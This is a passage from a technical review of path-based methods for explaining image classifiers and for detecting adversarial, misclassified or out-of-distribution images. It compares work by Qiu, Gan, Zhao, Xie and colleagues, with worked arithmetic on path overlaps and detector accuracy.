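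Another variant works forwards. It picks the most active neurons in each layer while the network is still running, so the extraction can overlap with the classification. This changes what the path means, because the selection no longer starts from the predicted class. The path becomes a list of strongly active neurons, and Liu and colleagues had already found that such lists can mislead.

### How much of the score the path carries

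The share θ applies to one step at a time, so the losses can multiply when the network runs with only the synapses on the path. The kept neurons that feed the class neuron originally supplied at least a share θ of its value, but each of them may now have as little as a share θ of its own value. Ignoring the constant that each neuron adds, and assuming non-negative inputs, a path through L layers of synapses guarantees only θ^L of the original score. For VGG-16, which has sixteen such layers, the guarantee is 1/65,536 of the score at θ = 0.5 and about 18.5% at θ = 0.9.

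Real paths should do better than this, because the last product the rule keeps often overshoots the target. But unlike Wang and colleagues' selection rule, the procedure doesn't check that the path alone gives the same prediction. An effective path records where most of the score came from, which is a weaker property than reproducing the prediction.

Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) test for the stronger property in *Seeing Through Circuits*, where they look for class-specific subnetworks in vision transformers. The main components of these networks are attention heads and small fully connected blocks. For each photograph, they use a copy in which an image-generating model has painted over the object. They replace the signal on each connection between components in turn with the signal from the painted-over copy, and remove the connection if the class score hardly changes. Then they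 measure the network's accuracy with only the remaining connections. Their method tests the effect of each connection, whereas the backward rule is used to infer it from the products.

### Merging paths by union

Each synapse is either on an image's effective path or not, so Qiu and colleagues can merge the paths of many images by taking their union. They can merge the paths in any order and add a new image's path later without recomputing the others.

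Control gates are harder to merge. Suppose one image has gates of 3 for channel A and 0 for channel B, and another has 0 and 3. Averaging them gives 1.5 for both channels, a setting that the optimiser never tried on either image and that may preserve neither prediction. Taking the larger gate for each channel has the same problem. Making the gates binary would allow a union, but it would discard the rescaling that the gated network's accuracy partly depends on. This is presumably why the class-level gates in the 2019 follow-up by Wang, Hu and Su required new training for each class.

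Recording synapses also makes the union more informative. In the toy network, the two images' paths together contain all four hidden neurons but only four of the five synapses, leaving out the negative one from a2 to d.

The union has a cost, which is that it forgets how often each synapse was used. A synapse on the path of one tabby cat in a thousand counts as much as a synapse on the path of every tabby cat. If a synapse is on the paths of a share f of a class's images, it belongs to the union of n randomly chosen images with probability 1 − (1 − f)^n:

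| Share of images that use the synapse | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |

An ImageNet class has roughly 1,000 training images, so its merged path contains nearly every synapse that even one image in a hundred uses.

Rarely used synapses can easily outnumber common ones in a class path. Suppose every image in a class uses the same 2% of the network's synapses, the core, plus a random hundredth of a further 20%. A single image's path then contains about 2.2% of the synapses, but the class path, the union of these paths, contains 22%. Ten elevenths of the class path consists of synapses that any given image has only a 1% chance of using. If a second class had a completely different core but drew on the same 20%, the Jaccard similarity of the two class paths would be 20/24,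 or 0.83. Class paths can therefore overlap heavily even when the classes have distinct cores.

Gan and colleagues found that their union of neurons starts to saturate at around 100 images and doesn't fill the network when they add more. They also report that the share of important neurons is generally below 5%, even at θ = 0.9. Once the union saturates, the class path doesn't depend much on the number of images. But a curve over 100 images can look flat while the union is still growing, because neurons that only one image in a thousand uses are added too slowly to notice. Keeping only units that are on the paths of at least, say, a tenth of the class's images would reduce this problem, and would give about the same path for 100 images as for 1,000.

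### What remains after merging everything

Merging the paths for the whole training set, across all classes, gives a single path for the network. Qiu and colleagues found that the share of synapses in this path ranges from 13.8% in LeNet-5, a small network for handwritten digits, to 41.7% in Inception-v4, a much larger network for ImageNet. So more than half of each network's synapses never supplied a large enough product for any correctly classified training image.

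The rule itself accounts for part of the unused network. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so a synapse with a negative weight always gives a product of zero or less, and the rule can never select it. Only the first layer can be an exception, because its inputs may be negative. If about half of a network's weights are negative, the merged path can't keep much more than half of the synapses, however many images go into it. Inception-v4's 41.7% would then be more than four fifths of the synapses available, and LeNet-5's 13.8% a little over a quarter.

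For ResNet-50, Qiu and colleagues also merged the paths of ImageNet classes one after another and plotted the size of the merged path. This curve can only rise, and it tends to flatten because each synapse can be added only once. Flattening alone therefore does not show that classes share anything. If every class picked 5% of the synapses at random, the merged path would contain 40% of them after ten classes and 92% after fifty, and the curve would be nearly flat after that.

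The level at which the curve stops is more informative. For Inception-v4, the union of the class paths stops at 41.7% of the synapses. If only half of the synapses were available and 1,000 classes chose from them independently, each class path would have to hold only about 0.1% of the synapses to produce that union. Class paths are almost certainly larger than that, so they must draw largely on the same synapses.

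### How much the classes overlap

Qiu and colleagues compared the class paths directly, using Jaccard similarity. In LeNet-5, the mean similarity over the 45 pairs of digits is 0.46. The digit "1" has a similarity of about 0.35 to the others, and the 36 pairs without it average about 0.49. The most similar pair is 5 and 8, at 0.60. Qiu and colleagues call this path specialization, meaning that each class has a path of its own.

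If the paths of two digits have the same number of synapses and a Jaccard similarity of 0.5, they share two thirds of their synapses. With s synapses in each path and x shared, the union has 2s − x synapses, and setting x / (2s − x) to 0.5 gives x = 2s/3. In general, the shared fraction is 2J/(1 + J), where J is the Jaccard similarity. This is 63% for the mean similarity of 0.46 and 75% for digits 5 and 8.

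This conversion assumes paths of equal size, which is doubtful for the digit "1". A "1" is usually a single thin stroke, so it probably activates fewer neurons than an "8" and has a smaller path. If its path had 400 synapses, all shared with a 1,000-synapse path for "8", the Jaccard similarity would be 0.4. A value of 0.35 could therefore mean that a digit uses different synapses from the others, or that it uses almost only a subset of theirs. Publishing the size of each path and of their intersection would distinguish these cases.

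The comparison on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs, is better evidence that the paths are related to the classes. The dataset's 100 classes form 20 superclasses, such as fish or flowers, with five classes each. In Qiu and colleagues' matrix of 15 classes, the similarity is about 0.52 within a superclass and about 0.43 between superclasses. If the paths are equal in size, a class shares about 68% of its path with a related class and 60% with an unrelated one. The difference is in the expected direction but small compared with what all the classes have in common. Some of the difference may come from backgrounds, since photographs of fish tend to be blue.

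The circuits that Żukowska and colleagues found offer a partial check on that last explanation. The painted-over copy of a photograph keeps its background, so a connection that carries only background gives nearly the same signal in both versions and is left out of the circuit. The circuits still overlap more for related classes than for unrelated ones, although circuits for the same class also differed between runs.

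Gan and colleagues compared class paths made of neurons, with θ = 0.5, and described them as significantly different from each other:

| Network and dataset | Source | Mean similarity | Highest similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, ten digits | Qiu and colleagues | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| AlexNet, ten random ImageNet classes | Gan and colleagues | 0.362 | 0.382 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Gan and colleagues | 0.376 | 0.409 |
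| ResNet-18, ten CIFAR-10 classes | Gan and colleagues | 0.612 | 0.651 |

Gan and colleagues don't define the similarity where they report it. If it is the Jaccard similarity, two ImageNet classes in AlexNet share about 53% of their paths. If it is the share of one path that lies in the other, the classes share 36%. Gan and colleagues attribute the higher figure for CIFAR-10 to its classes, which resemble each other more than ten random ImageNet classes do. They may be right, and the ResNet-50 result suggests that the type of network isn't the cause. But CIFAR-10 images are also much smaller, and each class has 5,000 of them, so a class path may fill more of the network.

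### What chance would give

Whether 0.46 is high or low depends on what two unrelated paths would give. Ecologists have the same difficulty when they ask whether two bird species live on the same islands more often than chance would explain. Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues (2019), in *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data*, proved that two independent random sets with kept shares p₁ and p₂ have an expected Jaccard similarity of

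p₁p₂ / (p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂)

When the shares are equal, this simplifies to p / (2 − p). They propose subtracting the expected value from the observed one, so that zero means no association.

Each digit's path is part of LeNet-5's overall path, so it keeps at most 13.8% of the synapses. For random sets no larger than that, the formula gives an overlap of at most 0.07. The observed mean is 0.46, more than six times as high, and even the value for the digit 1 is far above 0.07. The digits' paths therefore share much more than random sets would, which is nearly the opposite of what "specialization" suggests.

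A significance test would strongly confirm this but add little. With 100,000 synapses, Chung and colleagues' formula gives the chance value a standard deviation of about 0.0014, so almost any real difference would count as significant. More seriously, they assume that every synapse is equally likely to be on the path, which is certainly false in a network.

The most obvious reason is that paths can keep different shares of the synapses in different layers. Suppose a network has 1,000 synapses in an early layer and 9,000 in a late one, and each class path keeps a random 80% of the early synapses and a random 2% of the late ones, or 980 in total. The overall kept share is 9.8%, for which the formula gives a chance similarity of 0.05. But two such paths share about 640 synapses in the early layer and about 4 in the late one, so their Jaccard similarity is 0.49. Random choices within each layer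 would therefore reproduce the figure for the digits.

A layer-by-layer baseline would compute the expected overlap in each layer from that layer's own kept share and then add up the layers. Qiu and colleagues plot the kept shares needed for this calculation. Reporting an observed and an expected similarity for each layer would be even better, since the question is usually whether classes separate in the late layers after sharing the early ones. *Routing the Lottery* (2026), which trains separate subnetworks for different parts of a dataset, computes the Jaccard similarity both for the whole network and for each layer. It also compares the similarities on CIFAR-10 with how closely the class names are related in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy.

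Some synapses within a layer also have little or no chance of being selected. Those with negative weights are never selected. If they make up half of LeNet-5's synapses, each digit's path keeps up to 28% of the rest, and the similarity expected by chance rises from 0.07 to about 0.16. The handwritten digits sit roughly within a 20-by-20 box in a 28-by-28 image, so if black is stored as zero, synapses from the blank border almost never contribute. The paths of all ten digits leave out these same synapses, which raises their similarity even if the digits share no features.

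The mean similarity between digits' paths in LeNet-5 and the share of synapses on its overall path are both compatible with a case in which no digit's path reflects its shape. Suppose that the synapses on the overall path are a common pool, the only ones that ever carry much, and that each digit uses a random 63% of them. Each digit's path would then keep about 8.7% of the network's synapses, and two digits' paths would have a Jaccard similarity of 0.46. The ten paths together would cover practically the whole pool, as observed.

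The variation between pairs is evidence against this. Random draws of equal size from a large pool would give nearly the same similarity for every pair, but the digits 5 and 8 reach 0.60, and CIFAR-100's superclasses show up in the matrix. The ImageNet results look more like random draws. In AlexNet, nine tenths of the pairs had a similarity of at most 36.6%, against a mean of 36.2%. Across all 499,500 pairs of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, Gan and colleagues found a maximum of only 0.44, and they conclude that their ten random classes were representative. That maximum is still surprisingly low. ImageNet contains pairs such as "tabby cat" and "tiger cat", whose gates Wang and colleagues had found hard to separate, and one would expect the similarity of such a pair to exceed the average by more than a few points.

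Yu and colleagues went further and called the critical paths of different classes "almost exclusive from each other" in the higher layers, where they select 52 of 512 filters for each CIFAR-10 class. Two random selections of that size would share about five filters, so chance alone would produce nearly exclusive paths. The paths can't all be fully separate, because ten classes with 52 filters each would need 520. This result is consistent with the large overlaps found in other studies, since Yu and colleagues compare small selections in late layers and the other studies compare unions over the whole network.

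The matrices also don't compare two separate batches of one class, since their diagonal is 1 by definition. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether a similarity of 0.44 between two classes, about the highest in ImageNet, is low. It would be low if two halves of the tabby cat images had a similarity of 0.9, but not if they had a similarity of 0.45.

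## Detecting adversarial images by how well they fit their class path

If images of a class tend to use the same synapses, an adversarial image should use some that images of its predicted class rarely or never use. Qiu and colleagues built a detector on this idea. It extracts the effective path of a new image and measures how much of that path lies inside the stored path of the class that the network predicts.

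### Image-class similarity

The measure is a simple share:

similarity = synapses in both the image's path and the class path / synapses in the image's path

Jaccard similarity would work badly here because one image's path is much smaller than a class path. Suppose an image's path has 1,000 synapses, and 900 of them are among the 10,000 in the class path. The share of the image's path that lies in the class path is 0.9, but the Jaccard similarity is only about 0.09, and it couldn't exceed 0.1 even if the image fitted perfectly.

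Every training image whose path went into the class path has a similarity of exactly 1. The detector therefore needs images from outside the training set to learn which similarity scores are normal. A new normal image scores below 1 whenever it uses a synapse that no training image of its class used.

Adversarial images also overlap substantially with the path of the class the network wrongly predicts. In LeNet-5, the class paths of the digits 5 and 8 share about three quarters of their synapses. If a "5" that the network reads as an "8" kept its old path entirely, about three quarters of that path would lie inside the path for "8". The real figure would be higher, since the synapses that many images use are the most likely to be in both class paths. The detector has to distinguish adversarial images from normal ones within the narrow range between that figure and 1.

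A single share for the whole path makes this harder, because the layers with the most synapses dominate that share. Suppose an image's path has 9,000 synapses in an early layer, where most classes use the same ones, and 1,000 in a late layer. A normal image scores 0.95 in the early layer and 0.90 in the late one, while an adversarial image scores 0.94 and 0.50. Over the whole path, the two images score 0.945 and 0.896, a difference of only 0.05 compared with 0.40 in the late layer. Qiu and colleagues therefore also compute the similarity separately for each layer.

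### The second-ranked class

The detection method also uses the image's similarity to the path of the class with the second-highest score. An attacker usually wants to change the image as little as possible, so many attacks stop soon after a wrong class overtakes the right one, often leaving the right class in second place. The altered photograph of a tabby cat still has the cat's fur and ears, and much of the evidence for "tabby cat" survives in the network. The image therefore fits the path of its second-ranked class unusually well. There is no particular reason for a normal photograph to fit the path of its second-ranked class, which is just the highest-scoring wrong class.

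Two studies that define pathways differently are consistent with this explanation. *Understanding the Role of Pathways in a Deep Neural Network* (2024) compares the pathways of an original image, its adversarial version and a real image of the wrong class, using 400 such groups from CIFAR. Across the layers, the adversarial image's pathway gradually moves away from the original's and towards the wrong class's, resembling both in some layers. *Interpreting Adversarial Attacks and Defences using Architectures with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) reports that attacks increase the overlap between the active subnetworks of different classes. That experiment used fully connected networks and counted all active pathways, not only the strongest contributors, so it supports the explanation only indirectly.

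The explanation has limits. The detector could mistake a normal photograph of a tiger cat for an attack, because the photograph probably fits the path for "tabby cat" well too, as the two classes are so similar. An attack that continues far beyond the point where the prediction changes may also push the right class out of second place.

### The linear score

Let sₗ be the image's similarity to its predicted class in layer l, and tₗ the corresponding similarity for the second-ranked class. Qiu and colleagues combine them in a linear score:

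score = Σ aₗ · sₗ − Σ bₗ · tₗ

The weights aₗ and bₗ come from fitting the score to examples. A low score suggests an adversarial image. In the example above, suppose the late layer has weights of 1 and all other weights are 0. If the similarity to the second-ranked class in that layer is 0.40 for the normal image and 0.70 for the adversarial one, the normal image scores 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 and the adversarial one scores 0.50 − 0.70 = −0.20. The scores differ by 0.70, whereas the whole-path similarities differ by 0.05.

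The score has two weights per layer, so about 16 for AlexNet, which has eight layers, and about 100 for ResNet-50, while the gate-based detector takes 4,224 numbers as input for VGG-16. Because the linear score has so few weights, it doesn't need many training examples and is less prone to overfitting to one attack. Its weights also show which layers the decision depends on.

### Accuracy

Qiu and colleagues tested the detector mainly on six attacks. They fit it on 10% of the adversarial examples and tested it on the rest. The AUROC was 0.92 to 0.95 on LeNet, 0.85 to 0.86 on AlexNet and 0.88 to 0.89 on ResNet-50. The lowest AUROC was 0.82, and it was 0.94 on one targeted attack.

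The result for the targeted attack makes sense because the target class is usually unrelated to the image, so the image fits that class's path poorly. Untargeted attacks tend to end in a class similar to the original one, which makes them harder to detect, as Wang and colleagues had found with their gates.

A detector with an AUROC of 0.86 can still miss many adversarial images and raise many false alarms. If the scores of normal and adversarial images followed two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of normal images would catch only about 45% of adversarial ones. At an AUROC of 0.95, it would catch about 75%. If 1% of images were adversarial, the AlexNet detector, at that threshold, would raise about 45 correct alarms and 495 false ones per 10,000 images.

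### Comparison with the control gates

Qiu and colleagues also tested the gate-based detector on attacks that had appeared in the fitting data and on attacks that hadn't. They concluded that effective paths are more accurate and apply more broadly. Gan and colleagues later compared the two methods with Ptolemy, their own path-based system. On AlexNet, they report average scores over five attacks of about 0.92 for effective paths and about 0.83 for gates. For the Carlini-Wagner attack, which leaves the top two classes with similar confidence, the scores are 0.94 and 0.85.

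The absolute scores differ between the two papers, however. Effective paths on AlexNet score 0.85 to 0.86 in the first and about 0.92 in the second, even though Gan and colleagues say they used the same attacks as the earlier work. That difference of at least 0.06 is two thirds of the gap between paths and gates. The final classifier may explain it, since Gan and colleagues use a random forest, which combines the votes of many small decision trees. The two papers also share authors, so the second isn't an independent check on the first. Zhao and colleagues independently re-tested effective paths on smaller datasets and found that accuracy varied widely from attack to attack.

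The difference in speed is larger. On AlexNet, Qiu and colleagues measured 1.43 seconds to extract an effective path and 106.4 seconds to learn the gates, about 74 times as long. The difference in method explains only part of this gap. Learning the gates takes 30 gradient steps, each typically requiring about as much computation as three classifications, for a total of roughly 90. Gan and colleagues' measurements put path extraction in software on AlexNet at about 15 classifications. On that estimate, learning the gates should be about six times slower, so the rest of the gap probably comes from the implementations. Even so, a method that needs 30 gradient steps per image would be hard to run on a live stream of photographs.

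### How many layers the detector needs

Most of the effective path adds little to the detector's accuracy. Qiu and colleagues found that accuracy stops improving after three layers of AlexNet and within ten layers of ResNet-50. Gan and colleagues found the same plateau on AlexNet, where extracting the path from only the last three layers gave virtually the same accuracy as extracting it from all eight and took about a tenth of the time.

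AlexNet's last three layers are its fully connected layers. If a detector works equally well without the convolutional layers, its performance is not evidence that the class paths found in those layers are meaningful. In ResNet-50, the last ten layers are the final three blocks and the output layer, so the other four fifths of its layers contribute little to detection.

This raises the question of whether the detector needs a path at all. Instead of tracing synapses, one could average the activations of each class in the last three layers and measure how close a new image comes to the average of its predicted class. Several results bear on this:

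- Ptolemy's forward variant, which doesn't start from the predicted class, scored about 0.05 lower on AlexNet than the most accurate backward variant. Tracing back from the predicted class therefore seems to help on that network. On ResNet-18, all the variants came within 0.01 of effective paths or did better.
- *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?* (2025) describes a detector that selects no units. It compares the full output of each residual block with the average output of each class, using cosine similarity. It calls the resulting sequence of similarities a feature path, although the sequence contains every unit in the blocks.
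- When Wang and colleagues gave an existing detector features from class-specific subnetworks, its AUROC improved by an average of only about 0.4 points out of 100 over the twelve combinations of attack and dataset.

The right control would keep the linear score and the attacks and replace path similarity with distance to the average activations in the same layers, but none of these does that. If the AUROC stayed the same, the paths would add nothing to detection. They might still save memory, because a path needs only one bit per neuron or synapse.

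Gan and colleagues' detector is also simpler than the linear score. As they describe it, the random forest receives a single similarity for the whole path and no information about the second-ranked class. Yet it is at least as accurate as effective paths in most of their tests. Either a single similarity is enough, or their choice of θ makes the whole-path number more informative than the example with 9,000 early synapses suggests. The choice of θ does affect the results. On what appears to be AlexNet, θ = 0.1 gave 0.86, θ = 0.5 gave 0.94 and θ = 0.9 gave 0.91. Gan and colleagues attribute the drop at 0.9 to class paths overlapping more as they grow, which fits the large overlaps between merged paths.

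### Ptolemy: running the detector during inference

Extracting paths in software is too slow for a detector that has to check every prediction, so Gan and colleagues designed hardware for it. They start with an accelerator, a chip that carries out a neural network's multiplications and additions in a large grid of units. They add circuitry to each unit so that it can compare a product with a threshold or save it for later. A separate block, the path constructor, sorts the products and builds the path. A small controller then runs the random forest, which takes about 2,000 operations.

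Two optimizations make this practical. First, fewer than 5% of the stored products matter for the path, so the compiler can discard all the products and recompute only those that feed neurons already on the path. This reduces the extra memory to 12.8 MB for AlexNet and 148 MB for VGG-19, a deeper relative of VGG-16. Second, the forward variant overlaps extraction with classification.

Gan and colleagues evaluate four variants. The table shows time and energy relative to an ordinary classification, so 1.0 would mean no extra cost.

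| Variant | Time, AlexNet | Time, ResNet-18 | Energy, AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward, ranking the products | 12.3 | 195.4 | 7.7 |
| Backward, fixed threshold | 1.2 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| Hybrid: fixed threshold in the first half, ranking in the second | 1.7 | 47.3 | 1.4 |
| Forward, fixed threshold | 1.02 | 2.1 | 1.16 |

On AlexNet, the three backward variants beat effective paths by up to 0.02 in AUROC, while the forward variant scores 0.03 lower than effective paths. On ResNet-18, every variant beats the gates by 0.14 to 0.16. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, the ranking variant scores 0.900 and effective paths score 0.898. The main difference between these two methods is that Gan and colleagues record neurons, while Qiu and colleagues also record synapses, so recording synapses doesn't seem to help detection.

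The headline figure of 2% extra time is for the forward variant on AlexNet, the least accurate variant there. On ResNet-18, the same variant more than doubles the time. The slowest variant takes almost 200 times as long as an ordinary classification on ResNet-18, because the number of important neurons grows with depth. For AlexNet, the backward variant with a fixed threshold may be a better compromise. It takes 20% more time but outperforms effective paths.

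The hardware adds 5.2% to the accelerator's area, mostly for memory. Gan and colleagues estimated time and energy by simulation, using a circuit design for a 15-nanometre process, and didn't manufacture a chip.

They also compare Ptolemy with DeepFense, which runs up to 16 additional networks to check the main one. On ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10, even the forward variant was 0.11 more accurate on average than the 16-network version, and it added 89% less time than DeepFense's lightest version. The accuracy figures for DeepFense come from its own publication, while the speed comparison uses a version that Gan and colleagues rebuilt for their hardware. On a DenseNet network, they report detecting every attack with no false alarms. This is surprising next to 0.94 on AlexNet, and it may reflect easy attacks more than a strength of the method.

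Gan and colleagues also tested attackers who know exactly how the detector works. Detection became less accurate, but they judged it still effective. They describe these attacks as a best effort, so a more capable attacker might do better. Similar detectors can perform poorly in such tests. In *Learning to Verify* (2026), for example, when attacks targeted each detector directly, detectors based on features or confidence missed many more adversarial images than the paper's own method.

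### Ordinary mistakes

Most of a classifier's errors don't involve an attacker. Gan and colleagues' AlexNet classifies only 55.13% of normal ImageNet images correctly. A path-based detector could plausibly catch such errors, because the class paths come only from correctly classified images, so a misclassified image might fit its predicted class poorly. Wang and colleagues measured a top-5 accuracy of 78.65% for AlexNet, which suggests that in roughly half of its errors the correct class is among the next four highest-ranked classes.

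There doesn't seem to be a published test of whether path similarity is also low for ordinary images that the network gets wrong. Qiu and colleagues report none. Gan and colleagues say that their system targets mispredictions from changes to the input "inadvertent or malicious", but their experiments use only deliberate attacks. They also don't say whether the normal half of their test sets includes images that the network gets wrong. If it doesn't, their AUROC leaves out almost half of the normal images that AlexNet would encounter. If path similarity is low for those images too, a system meant to report attacks would raise very many false alarms, though a system meant to report any unreliable prediction would benefit.

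Part of the gap comes from how the research is divided. *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations* (2019) notes that researchers have traditionally treated natural and adversarial errors as separate problems, and proposes one detector for both. The detector compares the network's class probabilities for an image and for altered versions of it, such as its mirror image. In the paper's examples, the probabilities stay stable for a correctly classified photograph and fluctuate for misclassified ones. The detector needs no access to the network's internal layers.

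*Relevant-features based Auxiliary Cells for Energy Efficient Detection of Natural Errors* (2020) is the work closest to a path-based test. It uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the predicted class's score backwards through the network and divides it among the units according to their activations and weights. The result is a relevance score for each feature map and class at several chosen layers. At each of these layers, every class has a small linear classifier that takes only the most relevant maps as input, and the system uses the agreement among these classifiers to detect natural errors. Like an effective path, the selected maps are specific to a class and come from a backward pass. But the method doesn't compare an image's own path with a class path, so its success wouldn't show that path similarity works.

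Other detectors for natural errors use activations without selecting a path. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, store the activation patterns of the training images and raise a warning when a new image's pattern differs from every stored pattern in too many neurons. By adjusting how many differences they allow, they could flag a significant portion of misclassified images with few false alarms. *Probing Network Decisions* (2025) trains a second classifier on one layer's activations to predict whether the first classifier is right.

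*Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023), an overview of such monitors, acknowledges that the methods it presents don't specify which layer to watch or how to treat the patterns of normal images that the network misclassifies. Qiu and colleagues' results partly answer the first question, at least for attacks, because the last few layers were enough to detect them. Answering the second would take one more experiment with either path-based detector. It would score the misclassified normal images as a separate group and check whether their similarities are closer to those of correctly classified images or to those of adversarial ones.

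## Detecting anomalies with one neuron per layer

Qiu et al. and Gan et al. tested their detectors only on deliberate attacks. But a classifier also assigns a class to images that belong to none of its classes. For example, a network trained on CIFAR-10, whose classes are animals and vehicles, will label a photograph of a house number as an animal or a vehicle. Zhao et al. built a detector called ADCP (Anomaly Detection based on Critical Paths) for three kinds of anomaly: adversarial images, images from a different dataset (out-of-distribution images) and noise. Each of its paths is a single chain with one neuron or channel per layer.

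### Scoring one chain

Take one chain through LeNet, a five-layer network, and the class "4". Zhao and colleagues run every training image of a 4 through the network and record the chain's five activations, so that each image becomes a point in five dimensions. They then fit a Support Vector Domain Description (SVDD), a classifier that learns from normal examples alone. It looks for the smallest sphere that contains most of the points, choosing a centre a, a radius R and slacks ξᵢ to minimise

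R² + (1 / (n·ν)) · Σ ξᵢ, subject to ‖xᵢ − a‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

Here xᵢ is the point for image i, n is the number of images, and ξᵢ is the amount by which the squared distance of xᵢ from the centre exceeds R². The constant ν, between 0 and 1, sets the penalty for leaving points outside the sphere. With 1,000 images and ν = 0.05, raising R² by 1 adds 1 to the objective and subtracts 0.02 for each point outside, so enlarging the sphere lowers the objective only while more than 50 points are outside. About 5% of the images therefore end up outside the sphere.

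A plain sphere would fit badly if the points formed a curved or divided cloud. Zhao and colleagues therefore measure similarity with a Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖²/s²), which falls from 1 towards 0 as two points move apart. This allows the boundary to follow the shape of the cloud.

Each new image gets a score, and a lower score means the image is less similar to the normal ones. The threshold for each class is set so that 95% of its normal images score above it. The detection rate is the share of anomalies that score below the threshold. The other 5% of normal images also score below it and are false alarms.

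### Searching by mutation

The search for a chain starts from one randomly chosen neuron per layer. At each step, the algorithm picks a random layer, replaces the chain's neuron in that layer with another random one, fits a new SVDD and measures the detection rate. It keeps the change only if the rate goes up. After 5,000 steps, the resulting chain becomes one of the class's paths.

To measure the detection rate, the search needs anomalies. For adversarial images on MNIST and CIFAR-10, Zhao and colleagues use 200 images per class from each of five attacks, and for SVHN 400. The attacks are:

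- FGSM, which changes all pixels in one step
- PGD, which takes many smaller steps
- JSMA, which changes a few pixels
- DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner (C&W), which look for a very small change that is enough to alter the prediction

In a second version, the search uses only FGSM images as adversarial examples. To detect out-of-distribution images and noise, it uses one outside dataset, which is Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) for the MNIST network and TinyImageNet for the others.

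In a 16-layer VGG network, 5,000 steps amount to roughly 300 proposals per layer. If a layer has 512 channels, the search tries only about half of them, each only in combination with the rest of the chain at that step. Two searches from different starting points are therefore unlikely to end at the same chain. Zhao and colleagues use this variation by running the search 21 times per class.

When a new image arrives, the detector looks up the 21 chains of its predicted class. Each chain votes on whether the image is normal, and the final score is the median among the majority's votes, or the most extreme score if all 21 agree. Going from one chain to three gives most of the improvement. For MNIST images classified as 3, the best three chains together caught 205 PGD images. Most of these were caught by all three, and each chain caught a few that the others missed.

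### Decision paths from relevance scores

Zhao and colleagues compared ADCP with effective paths and with Neuron Path Coverage, which Xie and colleagues developed for software testing. In ordinary programs, coverage measures how much of the code a set of tests executes, such as the share of statements. Early versions for neural networks measured the share of neurons that a test set activates, but a few images can activate nearly all of them. Xie and colleagues wanted a measure related to how the network reaches its decisions.

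The relevance rule uses layer-wise relevance propagation, in which every layer's relevances add up to the predicted class's score. In each layer, it selects neurons in descending order of positive relevance until their sum exceeds a share α of the score. Suppose the score is 10 and the relevances are 6, 4, 2, −1 and −1. With α = 0.7, the sum must exceed 7, so the rule keeps two neurons. With α = 1, it must exceed 10, so the rule keeps three. The relevance rule has one target per layer, always the same share of the class score, whereas the backward rule for effective paths sets a separate target for every neuron.

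To check that these neurons matter, Xie and colleagues ablated either the path or everything outside it, for each training image, and counted how often the prediction changed. These are the results for the settings they chose:

| Network and dataset | Share of neurons on the path | Predictions changed, path ablated | Predictions changed, rest ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-layer network, MNIST | 12.8% | 95.8% | 1.9% |
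| 12-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 20.9% | 100% | 0% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 17.9% | 100% | 0.1% |
| AlexNet, SVHN | 23.0% | 100% | 2.1% |
| VGG-16, ten ImageNet classes | 41.1% | 99.3% | 12.5% |

The last column is strong evidence because, unlike Wang and colleagues' control gates, this test leaves the kept neurons at their original strength. In VGG-16, keeping less than a fifth of the neurons reproduces 99.9% of the CIFAR-10 predictions.

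A rate of 100% in the third column suggests that ablating the path removes the support for the predicted class in particular. Ablating any fifth of a network might do serious damage, but even a network that had lost all information and always predicted "cat" would still agree with the original on about a tenth of CIFAR-10 images.

Xie and colleagues also divided each path into five equal parts by relevance. In VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, ablating the most relevant fifth changed 97.94% of predictions, and ablating the least relevant fifth changed 22.64%. Size can't explain the difference, since the parts are equal. In the 12-layer network, ablating the top fifth changed only 9.13% of predictions, although ablating the whole path changed all of them. Xie and colleagues conclude that every neuron on the path matters there. Another possibility is that several groups of neurons carry the same evidence,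 so the network can lose any one group and still make the same prediction.

### From image paths to class paths

The matrices for effective paths compared only different classes. Xie and colleagues also compared images within a class, layer by layer. In VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the paths of two images from the same class have an average Jaccard similarity of 0.671, against 0.320 for images from different classes. On the ten ImageNet classes, the averages are 0.549 and 0.322. Random paths that keep 41.1% of every layer would have a similarity of about 0.26, so paths from different ImageNet classes overlap only slightly more than chance, and paths from the same class much more. Part of the similarity within a class comes from the method, because relevance for all images in a class starts at the same output neuron.

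Xie and colleagues merge the paths in a cluster of similar images by keeping only the neurons that lie on the paths of more than a fraction β of those images. This removes the rarely used neurons that a plain union would include. With seven clusters per class and β = 0.9, the merged paths in VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 contain 8.7% of the neurons. Ablating a merged path changes the prediction for every image in its cluster, while ablating all the other neurons changes 4.9% of predictions. Even a single path for the whole class, with 7.9% of the neurons, preserves about nine tenths of the predictions.

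This result is less impressive than it looks because Xie and colleagues run only images that the network already assigns to a class through that class's merged path. A network with only the "cat" path intact would pass this test perfectly even if it answered "cat" to every image. Running photographs of dogs through the cat path would show whether it recognises cats or merely favours the answer "cat".

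Paths from two clusters of one class are about as similar as paths from two classes (0.316 and 0.320 in the same network). Xie and colleagues infer that a class can have several decision logics. But the clustering algorithm groups images by these same paths, so the low similarity between clusters is partly a result of the clustering. Similarity is also almost as high within a whole class (0.671) as within a cluster (0.703), which suggests that most images of a class are in one large cluster.

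The coverage measure compares each test image's path with the merged paths of its predicted class, layer by layer, and sorts the similarities into 200 intervals. Coverage is the share of intervals that contain at least one similarity from the test set. Coverage tended to rise when Xie and colleagues replaced between 1% and 10% of 1,000 correctly classified images with misclassified or adversarial ones.

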